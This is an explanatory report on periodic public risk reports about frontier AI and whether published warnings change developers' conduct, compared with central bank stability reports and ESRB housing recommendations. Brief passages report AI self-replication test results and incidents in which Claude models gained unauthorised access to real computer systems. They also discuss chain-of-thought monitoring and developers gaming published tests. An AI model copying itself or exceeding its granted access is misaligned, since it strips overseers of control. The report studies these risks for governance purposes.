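# Periodic public risk reports on frontier AI, and whether published warnings change what developers do

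## What is a periodic risk report, and who writes them about frontier AI?

A periodic risk report describes dangers and is published on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Central banks have long published such reports on the financial system. More recently, at least one AI company, a British government institute, an international group of scientists and several non-profit organisations have begun to write similar reports on frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. The companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called developers.

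The same general-purpose model can draft a contract and search a program for security holes, so its intended use is a poor guide to its dangers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk predate such models and deal with narrow systems.

The reports concentrate on a few severe risks. A model might help someone with ordinary technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon. It might find and exploit flaws in other people's software, on an attacker's orders or on its own. Or its operators might lose control of it and be unable to stop it from pursuing something they did not want. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with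 people who had only the internet. It also reports that models completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In tests of self-replication, where a model tries to copy itself onto other computers, success rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though the institute had no evidence of a model attempting this unprompted. These figures cover only models released by October 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

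### What sets off publication

Developers publish most of their safety information in response to specific events. When they release a model, they publish a system card describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, includes the results of its pre-release tests. After an accident, developers publish an incident report. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a third party had misconfigured the test environment, which let the models reach the internet while they were deliberately being run without their cyber safeguards.

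A periodic risk report is published on a schedule, whether or not there has been a launch or an accident. The clearest example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, the first in a series that the company expects to continue every three to six months. It covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff can use. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Risk Reports do not come out with each new model. That policy is the company's safety framework, which sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

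Periodic reports matter most for models that a company uses but does not sell. Developers run their newest models in-house for weeks or months before release. A system card published at release comes after that internal use, and a model that is never released may not get a card at all. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before any public announcement. In its second Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and data generation and that it had no plans to release. The model appeared to be stronger than anything the company sold, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model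 2"* (2026).

A series also lets readers compare one report with the next. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on goals its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". That change would have been hard to find by reading system cards for two different models. People also notice when a scheduled report doesn't appear, but nobody outside the company can tell when it has left an incident report unwritten.

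Reports on a fixed schedule can come too late, because a developer could train a model, use it internally and replace it within six months. Anthropic tries to address this by adding event triggers to its schedule. It promises an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly. The distinction between scheduled and event-triggered reports is therefore less clear in practice.

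### Who writes them, and what each author can see

Nobody knows more about a model than its developer, which holds the training records, test results and logs of internal use. The developer also decides what to publish. Anthropic lets itself redact the public version for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or personal privacy, but it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final text. The company's own knowledge is also limited, because it cannot see its competitors' internal work and its tests become less useful over time. In August it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier assessments because, as Axios reported, its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in ability.

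A regulator with legal powers could demand records that a developer withholds. No regulator appears to have published a periodic report on frontier AI as of early December 2026, although California and New York have passed laws that Maheshwari and colleagues discuss in connection with internal use.

The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. For two years it shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview on December 18, 2025, with the aim of cutting through hype and misinformation, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The overview pools the results, withholds the details of high-risk tests and deliberately avoids comparing developers. British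 officials may therefore know whose safeguards are weak, while the public knows only that safeguards vary between models and that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Testing a model also reveals little about how its developer uses it internally.

The International AI Safety Report involves far more people, but they have less access. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, and over 100 outside experts, whom more than 30 governments and international bodies had put forward, advised them, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The writers work mostly at universities, research institutes and non-profits, so they depend on published research and what developers choose to disclose. They write largely for policymakers but do not recommend policies. An interim update by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues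 (2025) carries a notice that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular policy.

Outside evaluators also publish assessments. One is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out work on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring that would feed into both company risk management and government risk tracking. METR also reviews developers' reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on that risk. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, assesses companies by name and recommends changes. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments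 to pause. Evaluators' access differs a lot, since those a developer admits as reviewers may read a nearly unredacted text, while the rest have only public information and anything the company volunteers.

Greater access to AI models does not make a report blunter. The British institute has tested them extensively but does not publicly rank their developers, while the Future of Life Institute ranks developers by name with much less access.

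### Why outsiders depend on the developer

Risk reports can disclose facts known only inside the company. Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that the company had run 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against bioweapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider would probably not have found this out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of the exercise, was moderately reassured, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot check.

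Elected officials are not much better placed to get details. US congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic for information after the July incidents. He then had to write again to ask which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs covered, whether the three known incidents were the only ones, and whether anybody had warned the company beforehand.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made the early case for a system that would not depend on letters like these. They argued that governments, other companies and independent experts need the safety information that developers have. Little of it was public at the time. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but they all described tangible harm from systems already in use, and near misses and foreseeable dangers were not tracked. As a result, regulators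 had been unprepared, and early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address general-purpose models.

They expected reporting to raise awareness of risks and to give policymakers enough information about the technology to regulate it sensibly. They also expected it to improve developers' conduct, partly because companies could learn from each other's failures and partly because scrutiny would push the less cautious ones to spend more on safety. They based this last expectation on other industries, including aviation and healthcare, because in 2024 there was hardly any evidence from AI to test it against.

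Their scheme is much more restrictive than publication. Government bodies would receive everything, including descriptions of current and planned training runs. Other developers, and independent experts who can keep the material secure, would receive test results, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses, without the commercially sensitive detail. A developer would get its competitors' safety information only if it contributed its own. The general public would not receive the information, and an argument for telling a vetted official about a dangerous ability does not necessarily justify telling everyone.

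Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that reports can leak trade secrets, damage reputations and help malicious readers. They also noted that a company may hold back unless it is sure its competitors will report too, and that governments may lack the staff to understand what they receive. The most troubling objection is that a legal duty to disclose test results could lead some developers to test less rigorously, so that they have less to disclose. To address these problems, they proposed giving other companies anonymised reports, protecting participants from liability, and penalising misreporting. Three of the ten contributors did the work at Google DeepMind, itself a developer, and the group was correspondingly attentive to what would make a company willing to join.

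They left the timing open, suggesting that a report might be due some number of days before or after a deployment, or when a model crosses some threshold of ability or risk. Both options are tied to a particular model. They did not list a regular company-wide report, although they did ask how often to report to different recipients. Research has been slow to fill this gap. Ziosi and colleagues left recording and reporting out of their 2026 survey of the field's open problems to keep its scope manageable.

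Even when outsiders can get a report, they may not be able to trust it. In January, Brundage et al. (2026) found that outsiders still lacked reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security were accurate. That may soon change somewhat. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. These auditors could check figures that other readers can't verify.

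### Informing oversight and changing conduct

The first question about periodic reports is whether they can inform oversight, meaning that someone with authority over a developer learns something useful in time to act on it. The second is whether the warnings in them, the published statements that a named risk is serious or growing, change what the developer does. Reports that succeed at one may not succeed at the other.

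Anthropic's August report was informative, but it is unclear whether it changed what the company did. It told officials and the public about a powerful model they had not known of, a higher risk rating and signs that AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its article on the report, Axios also wrote that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic may still have heeded its own warning, since a risk it rates as "low" may not call for a slowdown and it may have responded in smaller ways. Later that month it published a statement on improving its alignment and security work, but the statement opened with the July and August incidents, so we can't assume the Risk Report prompted it. The reports also have a second purpose that is hard to reconcile with warning people, because Anthropic's policy requires each one to explain whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks.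 In February, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its continued development did justify the risks.

Reports by official bodies can separate the two even more sharply. The British AI Security Institute's pooled results show that dangerous abilities are growing, but they don't single out any company, so none has anything in particular to answer. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, even though it argued that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. A minister could use such findings to draft a law, but developers can carry on as before until one does.

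A developer's own report raises a different difficulty, because the developer already knows the contents and learns almost nothing new about its models from publishing them. If it then changes what it does, the cause must be other people's reactions, the expectation of those reactions, or what its staff learned while preparing the report.

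## By what routes could a published warning change what a company does?

A published warning changes a risky practice only if somebody reads it, understands it and responds in a way that the company would mind. The company then has to decide that changing the practice is its best answer. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), an influential account of this chain, examines eighteen policies that make organisations publish facts about themselves, such as nutritional labels and school report cards. It found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

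### The action cycle

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, had already divided the chain into six steps, which they call the action cycle. For a warning about frontier AI, the steps would run like this:

1. A law, or the developer's own policy, calls for a report.
2. The report tells outsiders something new, for example that users can easily get round a model's safeguards against helping with weapons.
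3. Some readers notice this, understand it and see that it bears on a decision they have to make.
4. They act differently. A customer leaves, say, or an official opens an inquiry.
5. The developer notices and works out what the reaction will cost.
6. The developer responds, perhaps by repairing the safeguards.

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles complete all six steps. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display an A, B or C in the window, so diners see the grade when they choose where to eat. Owners with a C lose revenue, notice the loss quickly and know what to clean. State rules on disclosing medical errors fail at a much earlier step. Telling an error from bad luck can take a long investigation, some of the records are kept in county courthouses, and patients mostly go where their doctor and their insurance send them.

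Readers can also react in ways that don't help. A shopper who uses a nutrition label to pick biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat has responded to the label, but hasn't lowered their risk of heart disease as it intended. Fung and colleagues would say that such a label has effects but is not effective. A customer who left a candid developer for one that publishes less would be a similar case.

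*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) identifies "double-sided embeddedness" as the most important condition for successful disclosure. The information has to fit into decisions that readers already make, and their reactions have to fit into decisions that managers already make. A technical report that comes out twice a year fits into few people's routines. Intermediaries such as journalists and rating organisations can translate it, but they may have aims of their own.

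All these studies concern government mandates, which force every organisation to publish comparable facts at regular intervals. Warnings about frontier AI are often voluntary, and each developer words its own. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to look for other tools when nobody agrees on how to measure a risk or when officials cannot explain it clearly, and both problems are common in frontier AI.

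Companies can also act before a report is published. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public first saw their figures. A developer might likewise fix a problem because a report is due. The report would then contain no warning about the problem, so nobody could trace the fix to one.

### Who could react, and how

Customers can respond to a warning by leaving the developer, or by refusing to sign until it fixes the problem. But the most severe risks fall mainly on other people. A law firm that uses a model to draft contracts is no more exposed to an engineered virus than anyone else, so it has little commercial reason to pay for better safeguards. It also has only a few developers to choose from if it wants the most capable models. Fung and colleagues found that workplace labels on hazardous chemicals had little impact, partly because workers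 had little choice of where to work. And a model used only inside the company has no customers who could leave.

Investors can withhold money or demand changes in return for it. They care about a danger to the extent that it threatens the company's value, and they can lose no more than they invested, however large the disaster. Insurers can act more directly by charging more for a risky practice or making safeguards a condition of cover. But to set a price, they need to estimate how often losses happen, and there is no record of the worst outcomes. They may exclude those outcomes from cover, in which case a warning about them has no effect on the premium.

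Employees may understand a warning better than any outsider and can refuse work, resign or speak publicly. A developer that depends on a few hundred specialists has reason to listen. But employees who act on a warning risk their income and may have signed agreements that limit what they can say. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

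Rivals can copy a fix or advertise that their own product doesn't have the problem. Public rankings are meant to encourage such competition, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes itself as a way to shape AI companies as well as measure them. But a rival can also get ahead while a careful developer spends time on repairs.

Courts are a slower route. A written warning can help an injured person prove that the company knew of a danger and did nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that this prospect could push developers to manage risk better, provided the law requires documentation and outsiders examine it. Without such a requirement, companies tend to avoid writing dangers down. A lawsuit also generally requires a victim and a provable cause, so it is little help against a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

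A regulator can demand records, fine the company or block a release before anyone is hurt. It can also order specific changes, so the developer doesn't have to guess from a published finding what readers want. To do this, the regulator needs the legal power, staff who can judge the evidence, and enough information from the developer to know when to step in.

Finally, the firm's managers can act without outside pressure. Preparing a report may bring scattered test results to the attention of somebody senior enough to stop a project. But managers also stand to lose from stopping it, and they may have accepted the risk long before publication.

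### When a fix pays

A simple rule ties these reactions to the developer's choice. A firm that cares only about money fixes a problem when

cost of the fix < added chance of a reaction × loss from that reaction.

The "added chance" is how much more likely the reaction is if the firm leaves the problem alone than if it fixes it. If people would react just as strongly either way, the prospect of that reaction gives the firm a reason not to publish, but no reason to fix the problem.

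Take the developer whose safeguards are easy to bypass. All the numbers here are invented. Repairing the safeguards would cost $40 million, mostly because it would delay a release by a month. Suppose first that only customers can react. Leaving the flaw in place adds 2 percentage points to the chance that a group of large customers will leave, which would cost the developer $500 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million, which is less than the cost of the repair, so the developer leaves the flaw in place.

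If a regulator can also block the release, and leaving the flaw adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a block that would cost the developer $1 billion, the expected loss from the regulator is $100 million. With the $10 million from customers, the total is $110 million, so the developer repairs the safeguards, and may do so without the regulator ever blocking a release. In this example, any added chance above 3 percentage points would be enough to make the repair worthwhile.

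The calculation leaves out the public's losses. Even if the flaw exposed other people to billions of dollars of expected harm, the developer would still compare $40 million with whatever customers, regulators and others could make it pay. Real managers also have consciences and reputations, and they can only guess at the probabilities, so the rule is better for judging which way a change would push a decision than for predicting the decision itself.

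Competition can reverse the result. Suppose a rival would win $100 million of the developer's business during the month's delay. The fix would then cost $140 million, more than the $110 million the developer expects to lose by doing nothing, so the developer would leave the flaw in place. Each developer may reason this way even if all of them would prefer safer models.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes the same difficulty in keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough for people to catch misbehaviour. Most developers appear to value this, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that its competitors will do the same. Shared disclosure could provide that assurance, but it could also reveal that a competitor is not doing so, which might make the others less willing. A regulator that held every developer to the same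 standard would remove most of the rival's advantage, and in the example the cost of the fix would fall back towards $40 million.

### Why silence ought to look bad

So far we have assumed that the developer publishes its finding. Economists have a well-known argument that companies will do so even when no law requires it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the full number.

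*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Buyers suspect that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything that matters. Economists call this process "unravelling". The best firm discloses to stand out, then the second best does the same, and so on until only the worst is silent. If this worked for frontier AI, readers would treat a missing test result as the worst possible result, and developers would publish almost everything voluntarily.

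However, it depends on strong assumptions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, including that sellers know their own quality, that disclosure costs nothing and that quality varies along a single scale. Frontier AI developers only partly know what their models can do, and publishing a dangerous finding may help an attacker.

Milgrom acknowledged that his buyers can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know," but nobody outside an AI company can check that. Silence may also have an innocent explanation. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for its model GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". A reader who accepted that explanation would have had no reason to infer bad test results.

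People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, gave one player in a laboratory game a secret number from 1 to 5, which the player could reveal or withhold but not misstate. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it, but players with middling numbers often withheld theirs and profited because the guesses were too high. Guessers improved much faster when they learned the true number right after each round. Readers of AI risk reports seldom find out what a developer omitted, so they have little chance to improve.

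The assumption that everyone judges a product on the same scale is perhaps the least realistic one for AI. Everyone who buys apples wants more of them, whereas a model's skill at breaking into computers may attract a security firm and alarm an official. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests that firms may prefer to say nothing when they are unsure what their audience wants. Firms may also stay silent because disclosure would hurt their whole industry. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette makers, none of which wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others.

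### Cheaper answers than a fix

Requiring disclosure solves some of these problems but creates others, because a developer can often make a reaction less likely without reducing the risk. In the invented example, suppose that vaguer wording costs $1 million in lawyers' and editors' time. It cuts the added chance of a block from 10 percentage points to 3, and the added chance of losing the customers from 2 to 1. The remaining expected loss is $30 million plus $5 million, and the rewording brings the total to $36 million. That is less than the $40 million cost of repairing the safeguards, so the developer rewords the report and leaves the flaw in place.

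A company could also test less. Kolt and colleagues raised this objection to reporting duties for AI, but the theory behind it is older. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that can pay to find out how harmful its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. Compulsory disclosure removes that choice, so testing is worth less to the firm and fewer firms pay for it. Buyers can be worse off under the compulsory rule. The same holds when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm it causes even if it was careful, the two disclosure rules lead to the same outcome because buyers always receive compensation. That exception offers little reassurance about frontier AI, since no company could compensate everyone for a catastrophe.

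*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a developer could keep evidence of danger out of its reports. It could make little effort to draw out a dangerous ability, skip the relevant test, give outside testers a weaker version of the model or omit key results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues the opposite, that companies suppress evidence of danger when they have no duty to document it. The two positions are compatible if the duty covers the testing as well as the results. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if government could perfectly control what firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. Their example is a rule that requires bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for heavier ones. A rule for AI tests would have similar gaps, and new models would continually create more.

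Developers could also improve their published results without reducing the risk. When American factories had to publish their toxic releases, some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were possibly worse, and others only changed how they estimated the figures. An AI developer could train its model to refuse the questions in a published test but still answer similar ones, or it could choose easier tests from the start. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design their internal tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible, and that competition leaves less time to look for failures by attacking the model.

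Some evidence suggests that developers weaken their published commitments without saying so. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. For 64% of the material changes, the company did not say in its own account of the revision what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person checked it independently. The study also does not show that fear of a reaction caused the changes. Marked-up comparisons of the old and new texts, which Anthropic has published for each revision of its policy since version 2.2, make such changes much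 harder to miss.

A warning can also attract customers. A model that finds security holes better than most experts is dangerous, but many companies would pay to use it. In the decision rule, the "loss" from some readers' reactions then becomes a gain, and the developer has a reason to publicise the ability but not to limit it. The warning may still be true, and it is more convincing when the developer gives something up along with it, for instance by delaying a sale.

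## How do financial authorities report systemic risk and follow up their warnings?

Central banks have published periodic risk reports for about thirty years, and one European authority also publicly grades governments on how they respond to its recommendations. Both practices deal with systemic risk, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) defines as the risk of a disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. *Central Banks and Financial Stability* (Čihák, 2007) cites an estimate that banking crises cost an average of 15–20% of a year's economic output.

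### Why checking each bank is not enough

Bank supervisors mostly ask whether a particular bank could survive its own losses. Every bank can pass that test even when the system as a whole is fragile. Suppose ten banks hold the same kind of bond, and each plans to sell its holdings if it runs short of cash. That plan is sensible for any one bank, but if all ten sell in the same week, the price collapses, none of them raises the cash it needs, and the losses spread to their lenders.

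Systemic trouble can start in at least three ways, according to *Communication for financial crisis prevention* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2024), a review of twenty years of European Central Bank (ECB) risk reports. Imbalances such as excessive borrowing can build up inside the financial system, a large shock can hit the whole economy, or losses can pass from one firm to the next. The main worry is that several institutions will run short of money at the same time.

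Some systemic risk comes from outside the banks. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described a few hedge funds using borrowed money to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. After conflict broke out in the Middle East early in the year, hedge funds cut back their borrowing and amplified swings in British government bonds. A supervisor examining a single bank would have seen only that bank's dealings with the funds.

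### What counts as a financial stability report

Čihák defines a financial stability report as a regular, self-contained central bank publication that focuses on risks and exposures across the financial system. This definition excludes one-off studies, credit ratings of individual banks, and annual reports that describe how banks performed but not what could go wrong. It also excludes tables of indicators with a short commentary, because they lack analytical depth. An 80-page chapter in the German central bank's monthly bulletin counted because a reader could use it on its own.

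By Čihák's standard, Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a bank's account of its own risks, because they cover one company. The British AI Security Institute's pooled overview is closer in scope to a financial stability report.

The central banks of Britain, Norway and Sweden were among the first to publish financial stability reports, in the second half of the 1990s, after banking crises earlier in the decade. Čihák counted two central banks publishing them in 1995 and almost fifty by the end of 2005, most of them in richer countries. Fell and colleagues note that most central banks that publish these reports now do so twice a year.

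### From data to a decision

A financial authority's legal powers determine how easily it can get the data it needs for its reports and warnings. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the European Union's financial system, has to ask other public bodies. It starts with the EU's supervisory agencies. If they can't help, it turns to central banks, national supervisors and statistics offices, and finally to the government concerned. It normally receives combined figures that don't identify any firm. To get data on a single firm, it must explain why that firm matters to the system, and the relevant EU agency can ask for a better justification. The Bank of England can get much of its information more directly because it supervises banks itself.

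Analysts then look for weaknesses. Fell and colleagues distinguish a vulnerability, such as heavy household debt, from a trigger that could turn it into a crisis, such as a sudden rise in interest rates. A risk scenario combines the two and describes how the damage would spread. No single number measures financial stability, so the ECB's analysts use many indicators and models, study new developments in depth and talk to people in the markets. Typical housing indicators are household debt relative to income and the size of new mortgages relative to home values.

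Stress tests estimate how banks or borrowers would cope with a severe downturn. In 2022, Sweden's financial supervisor estimated that roughly 5% of new mortgage borrowers could be spending more than they earned by the end of 2023, and that the share would reach almost 14% in a considerably worse economy. The Bank of England stress-tests banks. It is also running its second exercise on the wider financial system, which examines how stress could spread through private markets, including loans to companies from investment funds rather than banks.

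At the Bank of England, the Financial Policy Committee decides what the evidence on systemic risk means. In July 2026, its twelve voting members were six Bank officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (which regulates financial firms' conduct) and five people from outside both institutions. A Treasury official attends but cannot vote. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) shows that the members discussed the risks and agreed what they intended to do on November 25. On December 1, they met the committee that oversees bank regulation to confirm their response to the latest stress test. The Bank then set out their judgements in its December report, so the committee had chosen its response before the public read the warning.

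British law requires two of these reports a year. In each one, the committee must publicly assess how far its earlier actions achieved their aims. Fell and colleagues caution that a central bank can set off the trouble it describes by overstating it. The bank may lose credibility if it warns too early, but by the time it is more certain, the crisis may already have begun.

Sometimes the committee only asks other authorities to look further. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), it asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. By July, the committee judged that rapid progress in frontier AI had significantly increased the risk to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures. It urged financial firms to act on a statement about frontier models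 that the authorities had issued in May. In November, the Bank warned about the borrowing behind the AI boom. It estimated that AI-related bond sales by large technology firms would more than double this year to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

The committee can also use macroprudential tools, rules that protect the whole financial system. One it controls directly is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in normal times so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in bad times. In July, the committee left the buffer at 2%. Such tools can be slow to take effect. Denmark's government decided in December 2021 to raise its buffer from 1% to 2%, but the increase took effect only at the end of 2022. A warning that arrives a few months before a crisis may therefore be too late for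 this tool.

In October, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) welcomed the committee's decision to let lenders offer more mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. It also asked the committee to consider how the rules could do more for home ownership without endangering financial stability.

In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council brings together the main federal financial regulators under the Treasury secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. It sends Congress an annual report with recommendations and can place a large non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. But it doesn't set a capital buffer, and it relies on its member agencies to take most other measures.

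### Eight warnings about housing

The ESRB has no macroprudential tools of its own. Its board consists mainly of central bank governors and other senior financial officials, and members cannot work in the financial industry or hold office in a national government. The ESRB can issue a warning, which identifies a significant risk, or a recommendation, which also asks for specific action by a deadline. The board decides case by case whether to publish either one, and publication requires a two-thirds majority. The ESRB's *Recommendations* page gives as one reason to publish that disclosure can encourage compliance.

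In September 2016, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) decided to warn eight countries publicly about their housing markets: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It addressed the warnings to the responsible ministers. In most of them, it was concerned about household debt combined with rising or excessive house prices. It did not see a direct near-term threat to the banks. Because the danger lay several years ahead, governments had time to act, but could also put off acting more easily.

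In June 2019, the ESRB moved from warnings to recommendations for six of the eight countries it had warned, all but Austria and the United Kingdom. It asked Belgium to introduce legally binding limits on risky mortgages. It asked the Netherlands, where people could borrow the full value of a home, to lower that limit, and Denmark to require larger down payments if it found that homes had become more overvalued. It also asked several countries to review taxes and housing policies that encouraged people to borrow too much.

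Austria received its recommendation later, at the same time as Germany, which the ESRB had first warned in 2019. Both countries then announced new measures, according to the ESRB (2022). The timing suggests that the recommendations may have helped, but the governments could already have been preparing the measures.

### How "act or explain" works

ESRB recommendations are not legally binding, but the European Union's regulation imposes a duty to "act or explain". A country that receives a recommendation must tell the European Parliament, the EU's governments, the European Commission and the ESRB what it has done, and justify any inaction. If the ESRB finds the answer inadequate, it informs the country, the Parliament and the other governments. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament can then invite the ESRB's chair to present the finding. The ESRB cannot impose fines, and it acknowledges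 in its handbook for assessors (ESRB, 2016) that it has no formal enforcement powers and relies on peer pressure and published results.

The assessors are mostly staff from central banks and supervisors. At least two of them examine each country, and nobody grades their own country. They work mainly from what the countries report about themselves but can use other evidence.

They give each separate request, or sub-recommendation, a grade with a numerical value:

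| What the country did | Grade | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Met all the requirements | Fully compliant | 1 |
| Met nearly all of them | Largely compliant | 0.75 |
| Met the most important ones | Partially compliant | 0.5 |
| Left a significant deficiency | Materially non-compliant | 0.25 |
| Met almost none | Non-compliant | 0 |
| Did nothing, for a good reason | Sufficiently explained | 1 |
| Did nothing, without a good reason | Insufficiently explained | 0 |

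A good explanation therefore receives the same grade as full compliance. This lets a country decline a measure that doesn't suit it, but a country may also get a high grade without taking any action.

The assessors hold what the ESRB calls a remedial dialogue before they settle the grades. Countries likely to be graded "partially compliant" or lower, or whose reasons for inaction look weak, can supply more information, and the assessors may then change the grade. The dialogue for the last round of the housing assessment took place in March 2023. Denmark used it to provide missing figures on the distribution of mortgage debt, and the assessors judged its monitoring fully compliant.

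The dialogue can also lead authorities to commit to action. After the previous round, Finland's supervisor announced that it would probably recommend a limit on borrowers' debt payments in the first half of 2022. The limit took effect somewhat late, in January 2023. Under it, lenders should check that a borrower's debt payments would stay below 60% of net income even at an interest rate of at least 6%, with exceptions for some loans.

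Finally, the assessors take a weighted average of the values and convert it back into a grade. An average of at least 0.9 counts as fully compliant, 0.65 to 0.9 as largely compliant and 0.4 to 0.65 as partially compliant. A country that disagrees can ask the ESRB to attach its objection to the report.

The Netherlands' average score made it "largely compliant" even though it refused one of three equally weighted requests, to lower the mortgage limit, and the assessors rejected its explanation. It carried out the other two in full, earning a 1 for each. The substance of the response counted for three quarters of the score on each request, while proportionality to the risk and reporting counted for an eighth each. On the refused request, the Netherlands got nothing for substance or proportionality but full marks for reporting, or 0.125. Its average was therefore (1 + 1 + 0.125) ÷ 3, or about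 0.71.

### The 2023 grades

The ESRB's *Compliance report* (2023) gave the final grades in September 2023, seven years after the ESRB decided to issue the first warnings. Three countries were fully compliant, two largely and one partially.

| Country | Previous round | 2023 grade | Requests without action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Largely | Largely | None |
| Denmark | Largely | Partially | Two, not adequately explained |
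| Finland | Partially | Fully | One, not assessed |
| Luxembourg | Fully | Fully | One, adequately explained |
| Netherlands | Partially | Largely | One, not adequately explained |
| Sweden | Largely | Fully | One, adequately explained |

In its summary, the ESRB counted action on 13 of the 18 sub-recommendations. Of the other five, it could not assess one, accepted the explanation for inaction on two and rejected it on two. But the chapters on individual countries describe two cases of inaction in Denmark and one in the Netherlands, so the number with action would be 12.

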